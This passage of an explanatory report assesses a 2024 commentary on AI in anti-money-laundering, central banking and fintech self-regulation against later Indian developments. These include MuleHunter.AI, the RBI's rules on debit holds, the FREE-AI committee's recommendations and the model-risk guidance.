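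Customers whom the model flags too often may face repeated questions or a frozen account, rather than a refused loan, and they may never learn why.

### Generative AI and deepfakes

Criminals can also use AI, and Bag is most concerned about generative AI, which produces new text, images and other material. In the brief, Bag expects it to help criminals forge convincing invoices and contracts, write phishing messages that trick people into taking part in laundering, invent identities for loan applications and make illicit payments look like ordinary business. Bag proposes better detection and verification, and more public awareness. The brief gives no cases or estimates of losses, so its account of these crimes was mostly a prediction in 2024.

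It also does not mention deepfakes, a threat that has grown since. The OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Bypass Facial Authentication and Commit Financial Fraud* (2026) reports that Indian authorities warned in June 2026 that criminals were using deepfakes to defeat facial authentication and liveness checks, which test whether a live person is in front of the camera. The Pioneer's *The invisible deep fake heist* reports that an Indian parliamentary committee counts deepfake impersonation and invented identities among the methods in active use.

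The size of the problem is harder to establish. CyberPeace's *Your Face Is No Longer Your Password* cites an 88% rise in deepfake fraud in 2025, but the figure comes from Jumio, a company that sells identity checks. The OECD's *AI Deepfakes Fuel Massive IPL Betting Scam in India* (2026) describes a scheme that used fake videos of celebrities to promote illegal betting, with estimated losses of 46.5 million rupees. By comparison, Indians lost about 225 billion rupees to cybercrime of all kinds in 2025, according to home ministry data cited in Gupta's *The Power to Freeze Money, and the Governance to Wield It* (2026). Over three-quarters of that went to investment scams. The total doesn't separate frauds that used AI from those that did not.

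Bag argues that the technology behind more sophisticated crime can also improve the defences, and an example in the HKMA guide gives this some support. A digital bank trained a model to compare the pictures that customers submit when they open an account. The model found the same unknown person in pictures from several supposedly separate customers, and similar backgrounds across more than 200 accounts. The bank says it now detects 30% more accounts that criminals use to move money. The model was only 65% to 70% accurate at first, but improved after people marked the suspicious part of each image.

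### India's search for mule accounts

Indian authorities have concentrated on mule accounts, which receive or pass on criminal money for someone else, sometimes without the holder's knowledge. Das announced the RBI's tool for finding them, MuleHunter.AI, after a pilot with two large public sector banks, according to Outlook Business' *RBI Introduces AI to Curb Financial Frauds*. It gives each account a risk score based on transactions, customer profiles and what it has learned from other banks. Twenty-nine banks had adopted it by July 2026, according to a finance ministry reply to parliament in TaxGuru's *Govt Deploys AI to Combat Digital Payment Frauds* (2026).

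The RBI's governor has said that the tool detects about 20,000 mule accounts a month (Free Press Journal's *AI-Enabled Tool Mule Hunter Detecting 20,000 Mule Accounts Every Month*). That number is weak evidence of accuracy without knowing how many of those accounts were innocent and how many mule accounts the tool missed.

Two other projects help banks share information. The home ministry's cybercrime centre, I4C, runs a Suspect Registry, which Joshi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Financial Crime 2026*, describe as a central database that banks use to block risky new customers and freeze accounts. Gupta cites a report that the registry held 3.29 million mule accounts by June 2026. The Digital Payment Intelligence Platform will score payments as they happen. Saha (2026), in *RBI Targets Mule Accounts With AI*, explains that it will rate both the payer and the recipient as low, medium or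 high risk. A bank might let a low-risk payment through at once, delay a medium-risk one and investigate a high-risk one, but each bank will set its own policy. The RBI expects to finish the scoring system in 2026–27, according to FinTech BizNews' *Development Of AI, ML Based Risk-Scoring Platform To Be Over By ’26-27*.

It is too early to credit these tools with reducing fraud. Frauds in card, internet and digital payments fell from 13,332 in 2024–25 to 293 in 2025–26, according to BasisPoint Insight's *Large-Ticket Frauds Drive Sharp Rise in Bank Fraud Value Despite Fewer Cases*. A 98% fall in one year, while the public was still losing billions of rupees to scams, is probably due more to how banks classify and report fraud than to better detection.

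### New rules for freezing money

A score affects a customer most when the bank acts on it. In August 2026 the Supreme Court ordered the RBI to set a standard procedure for mule accounts and other accounts linked to cyber fraud, as AMLEGALS's *Mule Accounts and Cyber Fraud* explains. The RBI's final directions, issued on 27 November, let a bank place a debit hold, which stops money from leaving, on an amount or a whole account that it considers highly suspicious. Banks must comply by 1 July 2027.

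The directions require much of the human judgement that Bag asked for. A sufficiently senior person must approve each hold, and banks must avoid freezing whole accounts mechanically, according to Webindia123's *RBI issues new norms for payment banks to tackle money mule accounts* (2026). The bank must promptly tell the customer why it placed the hold and how to get it removed. The customer has seven days to explain, and the bank then has seven days to decide. If it keeps the hold, it must report the matter to the police. If no authority orders the hold to continue within 30 days of that report, the bank must lift it on the 31st day if its own further checks are satisfactory.

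An innocent customer could therefore lose access to money for about six weeks even if the bank met every deadline. This is still better than the September draft, which Gupta says allowed 20 days for the explanation, 10 days for the decision and a hold of up to 60 days. Gupta worries most about small urban co-operative banks, which have the same duties as large banks but can't run a fraud desk around the clock. In Singapore the police issue such orders, so the bank does not have to make the judgement alone.

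### Bag's remedies and "AI washing"

Bag wants institutions to assess the risks to privacy, security and fairness before they adopt AI, and then to monitor it continuously. Independent third parties should review the systems regularly. Regulators and industry should jointly write guidelines on what AI may do, how it may handle data and how transparent it must be. Bag also recommends funding research, training AML staff in the limits of the technology, and sharing good practice among banks, regulators and developers.

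India has made the most progress on sharing, through the registries and MuleHunter.AI, and the November directions cover part of what Bag wanted from guidelines. Independent review is further behind, although the RBI committee's FREE-AI proposals address audits. The directions may help with review, because banks must keep the dates and reasons for every hold for five years (Business Standard's *RBI allows banks to place debit holds on highly suspicious transactions* (2026)). An outside reviewer could use those records to count how many holds a bank later lifted and check whether customers in some districts faced more of them.

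Counting the crimes that a system misses is much harder. In the invented example, the AI system leaves 995,200 transactions unflagged, of which 200 are illicit. A reviewer who checked 10,000 of the unflagged transactions at random would expect to find about two illicit ones. Concentrating on transactions that scored just below the alert level would take less work, but it would overlook any crime that the model rated as entirely normal.

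Bag ends by warning against "AI washing", or exaggerating what AI can do, and recommends practical strategies instead. The warning applies to some of the brief's own evidence. Bag calls AI monitoring tools "indispensable" in the introduction, but the success stories come mostly from the companies involved. For example, Bag takes the claim that HSBC cut its false positives by 20% from a 2017 blog post by the supplier, SymphonyAI. Before signing a contract, a bank could test a tool by having the supplier run it on the bank's past transactions, without showing the supplier which ones investigators had confirmed as suspicious, and then comparing the results with those of the bank's existing rules.

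## How central banks should use AI and regulate fintech

Central banks both use AI and regulate firms that use it. In *AI and central banks*, Bag treats research as the least controversial use, since AI can run simulations and compare economic scenarios without making decisions. Bag also accepts AI in supervision, which means checking that banks are sound and follow the rules, provided that people interpret the results. But Bag objects to letting AI control interest rates or the money supply, arguing that algorithms lack a sense of history, ethics and human complexity, and that a mistake in setting them could damage the whole economy.

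### Forecasts, documents and interest rates

The RBI already uses AI in its research. According to Bag, it combines machine learning with traditional forecasting methods and tracks inflation through online food prices. It uses text analysis to classify audit reports and study regulations, and it measures the tone of media coverage to judge how well its communication works.

Bag's main example from supervision is Athena, a tool at the European Central Bank (ECB) that lets supervisors search more than five million documents. Athena identifies each document's type, sorts it by topic, rates its tone and picks out the names of banks. If documents from several banks began to mention the same struggling property developer, Athena could gather them, and a supervisor would then decide whether the banks were in danger. The ECB calls this keeping a "human in the loop", meaning a person reviews a model's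 output before it takes effect. Supervisors also report errors so the system can improve. Bag considers the approach judicious.

The US Federal Reserve has an incubator programme to analyse data from payments and from its annual stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a severe recession. Brazil's central bank expects AI to make finance more efficient but worries about fraud, so it is monitoring adoption closely. Bag describes what central banks were trying in 2024 but gives no results for any of these projects.

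The boundary between research and decisions is also less clear than Bag's argument needs it to be. A well-known formula that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993 shows why. It suggests an interest rate i from inflation π, the inflation target π*, the gap y between actual and sustainable output, and a neutral real interest rate r:

i = r + π + 0.5(π − π*) + 0.5y

Suppose r is 1.5%, the target is 4% and y is zero. With a forecast of 4% inflation, the formula gives a rate of 5.5%. If a model wrongly forecasts 5%, the formula gives 7%. An error of one percentage point in the research raises the suggested rate by 1.5 points, even though the decision itself involves no algorithm.

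In India, a six-member committee votes on the interest rate. Its members can reject a forecast they don't believe, but to do that they need to know how the model produced it. Bag comes close to this point when warning that biased data could skew both forecasts and rates, and that synthetic data (artificial records that stand in for real ones) could also distort forecasts. People therefore have to examine the data and the model well before the vote.

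### Over-reliance and financial stability

Bag sees two ways over-reliance on AI could threaten financial stability, but gives no example of either. A central bank that depended on AI might be unable to manage monetary policy properly when the system failed or gave inaccurate results. A complex system might also behave unexpectedly and disrupt the markets.

The RBI's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025) describes similar dangers among the firms that a central bank supervises. Lenders whose models were trained on data from a boom may lend more while the boom lasts, then misjudge borrowers in a downturn and cut credit abruptly. If many firms use similar models, they may all do so at once. The committee cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped erase nearly $1 trillion of market value within minutes. Many of those trading programs followed rules that people had written, so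 the crash is better evidence about the speed of automated trading than about machine learning.

Lenders that share a model could all refuse the same sound borrowers. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of sound small businesses. If their mistakes are independent, all three will refuse only one sound business in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they buy the same model and feed it the same data, all three will refuse one in ten. The rate for real lenders would fall between these two, because even separate models tend to learn from similar records.

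A lender cannot tell from its own loan book whether too many firms depend on the same AI model. The RBI committee therefore proposes a central repository of the models that financial firms use, with the firms' names removed, so that regulators can spot this dependence. In the 2024 texts, Bag discusses failures within one institution much more than failures shared across institutions.

### Is there a cost to waiting?

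Bag argues that central banks need not hurry to adopt AI. A bank that adopts it does not automatically gain an advantage over one that doesn't. Countries also differ in their economies, cultures and laws, so a tool that suits one may cause trouble in another.

This is convincing for monetary policy, since the RBI loses nothing when the ECB gets a better forecasting model. It is less convincing for fraud, where the rivals are criminals who may already be using AI. The RBI committee lists failure to adopt AI as a risk, partly because AI tools are often the only effective defence against criminals who use AI. It also says slow adoption could widen the gap in access to finance, especially in rural areas.

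RBI officials have since encouraged lenders to use more AI. In August 2026, Governor Sanjay Malhotra described it as a capability to harness responsibly and "not merely as a risk to be contained", according to TechRadar's *India central bank head says AI can approve loans*. In September, Deputy Governor S. C. Murmu urged lenders to make more use of AI to spot early signs of stress among borrowers, according to Times of Oman's *RBI Deputy Governor urges lenders to use AI, ML* (2026).

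Malhotra has also defended the principle that matters most to Bag. Business Today's *Human oversight will remain critical even as banks embrace AI* (2026) reports Malhotra's view that the banks that succeed with AI will be those that fully understand what they deploy. All these remarks are about commercial lenders. They sound more eager than Bag's commentary, but none supports letting an algorithm set interest rates.

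The RBI surveyed 612 banks and other financial firms between February and May 2025 and found that only 127 were using or developing AI. Of those, the RBI committee reports, 28% relied on a human in the loop, 21% monitored whether their models or data were drifting out of date, and 14% carried out regular audits. The lack of safeguards may be harmless in some cases, because many of the systems were simple and customer support was the most common use. But about 80 of the 583 applications (13.7%) were for credit underwriting, which decides whether people can borrow.

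### How a fintech SRO works

The RBI cannot watch every fintech firm as closely as a large bank. India has more than 2,100 fintech startups, according to Bag's commentary *Can self-regulation navigate the fintech maze in India?* The commentary covers fintech in general, not AI, though some of these firms supply the models that lenders use.

The RBI's *Framework for Self-Regulatory Organisation(s) in the FinTech Sector* (2024) sets out how an industry body can become an SRO-FT, a self-regulatory organisation for fintech. The body must be a not-for-profit company with members of different sizes and types. Banks cannot join, and most members should be firms that no financial regulator oversees directly. Membership is voluntary, so the organisation gets its authority from the agreement each member signs.

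The SRO-FT writes a code of conduct, monitors its members and settles disputes between them. It can caution, reprimand or expel a firm that breaks the code, and any fine must be reasonable. It must report major violations to the RBI. It also drafts standard contracts between lenders and the firms that find customers for them. These contracts could give lenders the right to test those firms' scoring models, although the framework does not mention this.

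Bag writes that no entity may hold more than 10% of an SRO-FT's paid-up capital. The RBI's wording is slightly stricter and bars anyone from holding "10% or more", alone or in concert with others, so an SRO-FT needs at least 11 shareholders. The cap stops one company from owning the organisation, but a large member may still have influence because it pays higher fees. To limit this, the framework gives all members equal rights whatever they pay.

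At least a third of the SRO-FT's directors, including the chair, must have no active association with a fintech firm. The RBI can inspect the organisation's books, send observers to its board, remove directors and withdraw recognition. The RBI's rules take precedence over the SRO-FT's.

The weakness is that a firm facing punishment can leave. Expulsion will worry it only if lenders, investors or customers avoid non-members. Bag recommends incentives to join but does not specify them. The RBI also allows several SRO-FTs, which Bag sees as a way to cope with a fragmented industry. Each could specialise, though firms might choose the most lenient one.

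### Lessons from abroad

Bag contrasts India's approach with that of China, which has imposed stricter controls on non-bank payment firms. The United States has several self-regulatory bodies in finance, including the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) for brokers and the National Futures Association for derivatives. Bag acknowledges criticism that FINRA is too close to the industry it oversees. Japan also uses such bodies widely, including the Japan Securities Dealers Association.

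Britain replaced most self-regulation in finance with a government-backed system, and the Financial Conduct Authority now oversees most services. Bag cites the Takeover Panel, which regulates company mergers, as a case where self-regulation survived and succeeded.

These examples support a stronger form of self-regulation than India's. American brokers that deal with the public must generally belong to FINRA, so expulsion can put them out of business. The Takeover Panel has had statutory powers since 2006. An SRO-FT has neither compulsory membership nor a statute of its own, and Bag does not discuss the difference.

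Bag cites an Indian precedent, the code of ethics that the Internet and Mobile Association of India wrote for online video services. This code is closer in form, but an unfair loan does more lasting harm than an unsuitable film.

### Bag's conditions and the first recognition

Bag supports self-regulation on the condition that it has rules suited to each type of firm, safeguards against conflicts of interest and anti-competitive behaviour, and clear criteria for choosing fintech self-regulatory organisations (SRO-FTs) and admitting their members. Bag also wants independent oversight that goes beyond appointing independent directors, and asks the RBI to watch for regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the body meant to regulate it.

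The RBI's framework meets the first condition on paper, since it provides for codes that fit members' different activities. The conflict of interest is harder to remove, because an SRO-FT has to both discipline its members and represent them to the RBI. Apart from the SRO-FT's independent directors, the main outside check is the RBI, so the vigilance Bag calls for would fall largely on one institution.

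On 28 August 2024, eight days after ORF published Bag's commentary, the RBI recognised the Fintech Association for Consumer Empowerment (FACE) as an SRO-FT. The RBI had received three applications. Of the other two, it returned one with permission to resubmit and was still examining the second. FACE represents fintech lenders, and its members account for about 80% of digital lending volumes, according to Republic World's *Reserve Bank of India grants self-regulatory status to fintech association FACE* (2024).

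That coverage gives FACE wide reach, but it could make the association reluctant to expel a large lender. Recognition shows only that FACE met the RBI's entry conditions. Published decisions against members, with figures on how many complaints FACE received and upheld, would be evidence of enforcement.

The RBI's AI committee later suggested that these organisations draft AI policies for small firms to adapt, share lessons among members and maintain tools for testing models. These tasks mostly help members, and none requires an SRO-FT to punish anyone.

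### What the FREE-AI committee proposed

Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a computer scientist at IIT Bombay, chaired the committee. Its seven principles, or "sutras", are trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; systems that are "understandable by design"; and safety, resilience and sustainability. The committee made 26 recommendations, 13 to encourage AI and 13 to limit its risks.

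The RBI committee and Bag agree on many points that were already common in international discussions of AI. The committee usually explains in more detail how a firm would put them into practice.

| Bag's position in 2024 | The committee's version in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Keep human oversight | People can override AI, and they oversee medium- and high-risk uses |
| Test models regularly | Firms try to make medium- and high-risk systems fail at least twice a year |
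| Bring in independent reviewers | Outside experts audit high-risk or complex uses |
| Be transparent | Firms tell customers when they are dealing with AI and let them switch to a person |
| Avoid "AI washing" | Firms may not falsely tell customers that they use AI |

The committee classifies credit underwriting as high risk. An audit of a lending model would examine the data, the model and its decisions, including whether the firm can explain its decisions. The committee also says that customers should ideally be able to challenge an AI decision and ask for clarification. This would help with the unexplained refusals that concern Bag, but it is not a legal right to an explanation.

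Another proposal is that people check a sample of a model's decisions, perhaps 1%, to catch a gradual decline in performance. A lender that makes 100,000 decisions a month would review 1,000 of them. If a small community supplies 1% of applicants, the sample will contain about ten of its members. Suppose the model is wrong about 30% of them, compared with 10% of everyone else. The reviewers would expect to find three errors in that group instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To detect such unfairness, the lender would have to sample small groups more heavily.

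### "Innovation over restraint"

The RBI committee's emphasis differs most from Bag's in its third sutra. "All other things being equal", the committee prefers responsible innovation to cautionary restraint. It suggests that the RBI consider a fund of 50 billion rupees for shared data, computing and research, plus 10 billion a year for five years. It also wants supervisors to be lenient about a firm's first failure if the firm had proper safeguards and corrects the problem. The firm would still have to compensate its customers.

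Bag advises central banks to understand their needs and risks before they adopt AI. In lending, Bag also thinks it would be a mistake to lose sight of AI's benefits.

Small loans could cause the sharpest disagreement. The committee wants lighter compliance for AI lending to excluded borrowers, such as loans under 100,000 rupees, because it believes the cost of validating models discourages lenders from making these loans. But these borrowers often have few financial records, so a model is more likely to misjudge them. The committee says that basic safeguards must remain and that lenders must be able to explain decisions well enough to rule out discrimination.

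The cost argument also depends on how many loans the lender makes. If validating a model costs 1 million rupees, a lender that uses it for 50,000 loans pays 20 rupees per loan, while one that uses it for 500 pays 2,000. This difference is a better reason to help small lenders than to relax the checks on small loans.

Bag's warning about capture is relevant to the committee too. One member was an executive at HDFC Bank, which the RBI regulates, and another worked for Microsoft, which sells AI services. The committee needed technical knowledge, and industry is an obvious source. But the RBI report lists 19 meetings with regulators, banks, technology companies, advisers, academics and others, and none with an organisation that represents borrowers, so nobody in those meetings had the specific job of speaking for people whom a model had refused credit.

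### What was binding by December 2026

The 26 recommendations are advice to regulators and firms and have no legal force of their own. Some older rules apply to AI because they apply to any technology. Under the RBI's digital lending rules, for example, a lender must assess a borrower's creditworthiness in a way that an auditor can check. A lender that outsources a service also remains liable for it.

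In November 2026, the RBI added a cybersecurity rulebook for non-bank payment operators, with annual system audits. *RBI tightens cyber oversight of non-bank payment firms amid AI vulnerabilities* (Kawale, 2026) presents the rulebook partly as a response to weaknesses that AI creates or exposes. The rulebook deals with security, so it does little for people affected by a model's unfair decisions. The directions on mule accounts and the main duties in the DPDP Act will not bind firms until 2027.

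The RBI committee notes that SEBI, the securities regulator, published a consultation paper in 2025 on guidelines for the responsible use of AI in India's securities markets. The paper is a request for comments and is not binding. Any guidelines that follow would not cover bank lending.

The RBI has come closest to general rules on AI in its guidance on model risk, the danger that a firm loses money or harms customers because a model is wrong. The RBI (2026) released a draft on 24 June. The draft attracted attention because, according to Business Today's *RBI wants banks to have an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), it would require firms to be able to shut down any AI model immediately if it produces harmful or mistaken results.

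The RBI issued the final version of its model-risk guidance on 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026). It covers banks, non-bank lenders of every size and credit information companies. Each should have a board-approved framework for model risk, and a board committee should approve every high-risk model. Firms should arrange independent validation even when a supplier has certified its own product. People should be able to override, suspend or deactivate an AI model.

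This is close to what Bag asked for in 2024, but the document's legal force is uncertain. The RBI calls it guidance, and EconoTimes reports its contents as things firms "should" do and mentions no start date or penalties. It is safer to treat the document as a standard supervisors will expect firms to meet than as a binding rule. The RBI has said more AI-specific requirements may follow, but has given no timetable.

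Under the guidance, firms should also address two reasons a human in the loop can fail. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, and the other is fatigue from making many decisions. Suppose two lenders use models that each make 50 mistakes in 1,000 loan decisions. A careful reviewer at one lender catches 30 and leaves 20, while a tired reviewer at the other catches five and leaves 45. Both lenders can truthfully say that a person checked every case. A lender could test how well its reviewers catch errors by slipping known ones into the queue and counting how many they find.
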